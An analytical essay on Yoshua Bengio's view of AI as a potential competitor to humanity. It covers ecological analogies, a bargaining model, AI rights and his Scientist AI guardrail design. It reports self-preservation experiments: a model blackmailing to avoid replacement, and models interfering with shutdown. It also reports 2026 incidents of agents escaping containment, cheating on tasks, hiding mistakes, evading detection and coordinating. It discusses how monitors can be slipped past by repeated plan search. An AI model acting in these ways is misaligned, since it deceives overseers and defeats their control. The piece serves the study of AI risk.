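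Narayanan and Kapoor still defend their thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) presents their view and the superintelligence view as rival worldviews, each of which can seem self-evident to those who hold it. In a conversation recorded in January 2026, Future Knowledge's *AI As Normal Technology* (2026), Kapoor again defended the view that AI is an ordinary technology shaped by human institutions and incentives. In a reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic objects that AI may differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. That seems right, since slow adoption gives people valuable time to react but doesn't show what kind of technology they are adopting.

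### Who has to prove what

These replies rest on Bengio's view that the burden of proof lies with those who say there is no danger. In July 2024 he wrote that people should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because the stakes are high and alignment is unsolved. He complains that people who deny the danger often offer him an intuition when he is asking for a chain of reasoning.

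In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They argue that if an infinite loss could justify anything, people should already be bombing data centres, which almost no researcher wants. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny. In a survey published in December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

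A 5% chance is too large for the argument to be dismissed as a Pascal's wager, but the figure is based on researchers' opinions, and Bengio says that such figures cannot drive policy alone. He also points out that ChatGPT surprised most AI researchers, including him, so their guesses could be badly wrong in either direction. His argument about the burden of proof is a sound reason not to run an irreversible experiment, but it does not show that the bad outcome is likely.

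### From gorillas to invasive species

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues revised the comparison. They began by asking whether people and AIs could reach an agreement that benefits both, since people bargain with one another and species often cooperate.

The paper answers that such arrangements last when each side needs the other. The authors say a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction because it would then starve. They think an invasive species is a better model for AI. Predator and prey occupy different niches, or ways of surviving in the same place, but developers design AI to do what people do, and so to occupy the human niche. A native species that meets a competitor with large structural advantages tends to end up "in a diminished role, if it survives at all".

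The revised comparison improves on the extinctions Bengio cited in 2023 because an invader's advantage can be of any kind, not just intelligence. It therefore avoids the objection from Richards and colleagues that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. For example, when plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species.

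The word "niche" covers both jobs and physical resources, though. An AI that does someone's job takes their income, but whether that person also goes hungry depends on who owns the machines and how governments share out what the machines produce. AIs and people would compete directly for electricity and land, but an AI would need some money or power of its own before it could outbid or override people.

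The paper then discusses bargains between enemies, such as two countries with nuclear weapons. They can keep the peace because each knows that the other could destroy it, but the peace would no longer be stable if one found a way to win with high certainty. In July 2024 Bengio had made the stronger claim that deals work only when neither side can be sure enough of defeating the other.

A simple calculation shows where Bengio is right. Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p* and loses *c* either way. It expects *p* − *c* from fighting, so it will accept a deal that gives it at least that much, and people can keep at most 1 − *p* + *c*. With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, people can keep up to 0.6. With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.01, they can keep up to 0.02. Bengio's "only" is too strong, because a deal is still possible when one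 side is almost certain to win, but that deal leaves the weaker side with almost nothing.

The problem grows over time. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to honour a deal only until it can take over. If *p* will rise from 0.5 to 0.99 within a few years, an agreement that leaves people 0.6 today has little value unless something can hold the AI to it later. The calculation also leaves out that if such an AI wiped people out in a fight, no one could switch it off.

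### Competitors and predators in the ecological record

Bengio and his co-authors do not check how often introduced competitors drive native species to extinction. The check below only partly supports their comparison.

Introduced competitors are much less deadly to native species than introduced predators. Predators, mainly cats and rats, contributed to more than half of the recorded extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles since 1500. There are few clear cases of competition alone driving a native species extinct. New Zealand has about 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild, roughly as many as its native species, but only a handful of the native plants have died out. Competition usually leads to decline instead. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, helped by a virus they carry, but red squirrels survive in Scotland and elsewhere. The causes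 of a decline are often hard to separate. *Effects of the Invasive Common Myna (Acridotheres tristis) on Nest Site Competition* (2025) links an introduced bird to declines among native birds in several countries, and names competition and predation as the two main ways invasive species do harm.

One ecological explanation for why competitors so often coexist is that a plant that is good at holding ground tends to be worse at reaching new ground, so the weaker competitor survives by getting to empty places first. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models how an invader can upset this balance. If the invader has left its natural enemies behind and its seeds keep arriving from outside, it can eventually drive similar native species locally extinct, most probably where the environment is also changing in other ways. These losses follow a long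 period of gradual change, so some native species that survive today may still be declining toward extinction.

A superhuman AI that was better than people at nearly everything would not face the trade-offs that protect native plants. But it would depend on outside supplies of chips, electricity and data centres, all of which people provide for now. The record of competitors therefore fits the "diminished role" much better than extinction, which brings the revised comparison close to Russell's gorilla problem again.

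The record also undermines the reassuring half of the paper's contrast between predators and competitors, because predators do hunt prey to extinction when they have something else to eat. Cats on an island can live on rabbits while they kill off a rare bird species. Only a predator that depends on one kind of prey has to spare some of it. The weaker species' survival depends more on whether the stronger one needs it than on whether the stronger one hunts it or competes with it.

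Bengio and his critics both think the risk depends partly on whether AI still needs people for physical work. Richards and colleagues, three of whom work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, expect AI and people to develop a mutually beneficial relationship, because AI needs people as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They grant that this could change if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories without human help, but they think that is a long way off and that people could intervene at each step. Bengio argues that a self-preserving AI that could use robots for physical work would have an incentive to get rid of people.

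## 2025 and 2026: the behaviour of AI agents, and Bengio's alternative

In the autumn of 2025, Bengio told *The Wall Street Journal* that building machines much smarter than people, with preservation goals of their own, would be "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes the remark in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, under a headline that puts extinction "within 10 years". Bengio's own forecast in the article is milder. He expects major risks in five to ten years, and says extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable.

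Bengio no longer used the word "species", which is also absent from the abstract of his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. The abstract asks whether it is wise to design AIs that "could compete with us". His claim was otherwise the same as in 2023, and still conditional, but he now cited experiments. He said that in some tests, a model that had to choose between preserving itself, by which he meant keeping the goals people had given it, and avoiding a person's death might choose the death. A system can protect such goals without any wish to live, so the tests are more relevant to instrumental goals than to a survival instinct.

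### Tests of replacement and shutdown

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists several of these experiments. The best known is by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025 they gave models from several developers an office job in a simulated company, where each model learned that a new system with different goals would soon replace it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of the runs. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models used blackmail. The researchers stressed that they had deliberately closed off the harmless options and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

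Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a computer shut them down during a task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. Others rarely did so, and the rates varied considerably with the wording and placement of the instruction.

Figures like these apply to the test scenario, so 96% is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its employer. They do weaken LeCun's 2019 position that a machine will have no tendency to protect itself unless someone is foolish enough to build one in, because as far as anyone knows, nobody gave these models a survival goal. The tests provide much less evidence about the other half of Bengio's claim, because none of the models was superhuman.

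### The incidents of 2026

Tests also don't show how agents behave outside scenarios designed to catch them misbehaving. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI, as OpenAI later disclosed. Bengio cited this and similar cases in several articles and interviews that September. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in Time on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called them "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, on his website, he wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

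The news agency AFP then interviewed him. The headline phrase in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) comes from a sentence in which he described what AI companies say about the pace of development and added that they have a reason to say it, though the headline presents the phrase as his own. He said that people like him had long expected this. His main fear was of agents that could get through any company's defences. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious. His tone had not softened by late November, when CBS News published Raviv's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

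OpenAI gave a narrower account of its own agents. According to Begeek's *OpenAI révèle les dérives de ses propres IA* (2026), the company described six incidents from its testing, in which models lied or hid their mistakes and agents communicated with one another or used tools in unforeseen ways. It published them with a new procedure for reporting misaligned behaviour, tightened its monitoring and slowed some of its development. OpenAI thus treated the incidents as faults that a company can find and correct, but it also conceded that the industry has not solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for long.

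Bengio is right that these were losses of control in a limited sense, since the agents did things that nobody had authorised, but they are weaker evidence of a competitor. An agent that breaks the rules to get a better score is still working on the task its developers set, though by means they would have forbidden. A competitor with its own interests would want something even when it had no task. The agents that coordinated towards unspecified goals come closer to that, but much depends on whether such a goal lasts beyond a single run, which Bengio's description leaves unclear.

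### Reading motives into outputs

LeCun had accused worried researchers of expecting machines to have animal drives. Once there were transcripts of models blackmailing people, critics made a different charge of anthropomorphism, that researchers were inferring a scheming mind from a few alarming pages of text. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took it for a new word. Herbert Terrace later went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing followed prompts from the teachers.

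Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the study of scheming. They argue that researchers rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models' behaviour in terms that already imply scheming. A model trained on thousands of stories about computers that fight to survive may only be continuing such a story when it appears to scheme.

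Some of the evidence answers this criticism better than the rest. Lynch and colleagues included a control condition, and the results differed under it. They also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it had written that it was a test. If the model had only been playing a part for its examiners, one would expect the opposite. But a model's statement about what it believes is another output, and treating it as a report of a belief assumes part of what Summerfield and colleagues dispute.

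Bengio gives his fullest answer in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay published on his website on 11 September. He says that describing a system as "seeking" or "trying" is "shorthand for a mechanism", as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. He makes no claim about consciousness or human-like intent. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and he keeps the "as if" description because it lets people predict the behaviour.

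Bengio thinks self-preservation could come from either of the two stages of training. Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote those texts in pursuit of their own goals, and staying alive and in control of one's circumstances are among the most common themes, so a model that reproduces the patterns reproduces some of the goals. It may therefore imitate self-preservation. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers to problems they can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for replies that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system goes on behaving as if they were still coming. Flattery is a familiar result, because raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one. Self-preservation may also emerge at this stage as an instrumental goal, because a system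 that keeps running can earn more reward.

With this shorthand, Bengio answers the objection that his argument needs machines with feelings, but not the objection about evidence, because an "as if" description is useful only if it predicts something. The two sources of self-preservation should lead to different behaviour when another system is ready to finish a model's task. A model that imitates human fear of death should still resist deletion, while one that protects itself only for the sake of the task should stop resisting. The difference also matters in practice, because developers could filter stories about survival out of the training data, but they can't make it any less useful for a model to stay in operation.

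Bengio has used both explanations. In April 2026 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast about experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He could not see how this helped the models themselves, so he attributed it to imitation of people, who protect their own kind. In the September essay he explains cooperation between agents by their overlapping goals. Each explanation may be right about its own case, but someone who can choose either one after the event can explain almost anything. Bengio, to his credit, presents them as hypotheses.

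For the systems tested so far, "species" is too strong a word, and describing the mechanism alone conveys the danger better. The restatement reduces the machines' interests to "as if" interests, but this weakens the comparison less than it seems to, since an invasive plant displaces its neighbours without wanting anything. In 2023 Bengio worried that machines would be unlike us, but some of the danger he now describes comes from their resemblance to us. The suggestion of a lasting population with stable aims fits worst, because a change in the wording of an instruction can turn resistance to shutdown on or off.

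### Rights for an alien species

Bengio compared AI to a species again in December 2025, when he told *The Guardian* that giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake because people might then no longer be allowed to shut them down. He asked readers to imagine that an alien species had come to Earth and turned out to have bad intentions towards us, and whether we would then grant it citizenship or defend our lives. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of animals and AIs, replied in the same article that people would not be able to live safely with digital minds by relying on control and coercion. Anthis opposed both giving rights to every AI and denying them to all AIs.

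Bengio's analogy assumes that the aliens are hostile from the outset. He assumes nothing that strong elsewhere in his argument, and he disclaims this assumption in his later note on "seek" and "try". Some rights would also still allow a shutdown, just as laws protect dogs from cruelty but let the authorities put down a dangerous one. His objection works best against a right to continued existence, which would give an AI by law the self-preservation that he does not want engineers to build in.

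He had made the case more carefully with Eric Elmoznino in "Illusions of AI Consciousness" (*Science*, 2025). They leave open whether an AI could be conscious, but they expect more and more people to believe it as systems acquire the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They think this belief is risky whether or not it is true. Human ideas of equality and justice developed among mortal beings and fit badly with software that anyone can copy indefinitely. Bengio and Elmoznino would prefer developers to build AI that looks and works like a tool. Most developers are ignoring that advice, so Anthis's objection still matters.

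### Understanding without goals

Bengio's attempt at such a tool is Scientist AI, an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to increase intelligence and restrict the other two.

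An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as a person would. For Scientist AI, a program first rewrites almost every text in the training data as a record that somebody said something. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The program records that the company made the statement and leaves open whether the product is safe. It treats only measurements, proofs and the like as facts. The system's central part, the predictor, then learns to assign probabilities to statements about the world by looking for the best explanation of the records. If a thousand people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief. Because the training data marks facts differently from people's claims, users can ask what is probably true and not just what a person would say.

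Developers also must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people acted on its answers. Otherwise it could learn to improve its score by making its forecasts come true. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effect of its own answer, but the training doesn't favour one effect over another.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem. They call a predictor dangerous if its use is too likely to lead to a specified harm even though a guardrail checks its answers. Their bound is

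probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious plot would need many false reassurances that all fit together, which is very unlikely by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such a plot.

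The multiplication is sound, so the result depends on *C* and *R*, for which the paper offers arguments but no measurements. The paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes, misuse by people, and cases where the data are too poor for even a perfect reasoner to recognise a danger. *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology*, a hostile blog post, dismisses Bengio's proposal as anthropomorphic and "all metaphor without mathematics". The mathematics now exists, but the system has not been built, and even the program that rewrites the training data exists in the paper only as a list of requirements.

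Bengio's optimism rests on theory. He said in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could solve the problem. By January 2026 his optimism had risen "by a big margin", and he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share this view. In April he credited the change mostly to about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions.

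### From predictor back to agent

The most immediate use for a predictor is as a guardrail. It estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio considers both of the usual monitors today inadequate. A small one may be too simple to catch a clever agent, and a large language model may have hidden goals of its own, so it might let harmful actions through.

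But companies want agents, and Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that he had focused too much on a predictor that only answers questions. The extended design makes the predictor part of an agent. A program uses it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then carries out the best one. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that critics had once objected that this would make the safe system too easy to convert into an unsafe one.

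Some of the original worry returns. If the agent has Russell's task of fetching coffee, an honest predictor will give a higher probability of success to a plan that disables the off switch, and the program will rate that plan highly unless the safety goal rules it out. This can happen even if the predictor has no stake in survival. This design is still an improvement because an auditor can read the questions the program sent and the answers it received, whereas the goals of today's agents are hidden inside the network.

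The guardrail then has to remain reliable while the agent searches for a good plan. If it mistakenly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 3,000 harmful plans has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Bengio's solution is to make the agent and the guardrail a single network and train them together, so that training never pushes the agent towards plans on which the guardrail is unreliable. The system also estimates how reliable its answers are and refuses when it is too uncertain. If a description of harm has several interpretations, the system's estimate becomes less certain and it will probably refuse. This responds to Bengio's 2024 argument about loopholes in safety rules. The drawback is that the agent turns down doubtful work, and a company in a race will be tempted to relax the threshold for refusing.

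Bengio said in April that the mathematics for the predictor would carry over to the agent. The guarantee in the July version of the formal paper does not cover agents built on the predictor or groups of predictors that interact. Companies would most want to buy the agents, which have the least published support of any part of the plan.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether even the predictor is safe. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an agent to do the job. A guardrail could catch that answer if it detected the danger. The post's other objection is harder to answer. Good science usually involves actively looking for information, so a system that only explains what it is given may fall behind. Bengio and colleagues would put any such activity into separate code that people can inspect, but that again means relying on the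 agent.

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double computing costs, and a full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), enough for a serious attempt but not for a system on the scale of the leading companies' models.

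Bengio plans to start with a rough version that works as a guardrail, though it probably won't meet the theorem's conditions, and to use the time this gains to build the rest. He thinks a guardrail can be smaller than the agent because it only has to predict harm. This is in some tension with his complaint that small monitors are easy to fool, although a monitor that can estimate its own uncertainty well would be harder to fool. In the meantime, he asks companies not to let an AI system design the next generation unless they can trust it.

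Even a perfect design would not prevent deliberate misuse, which in 2023 was the route to danger that needed the fewest assumptions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone who wants AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system, "fend for yourself". He now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of it by accident. He therefore wants a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate one another.
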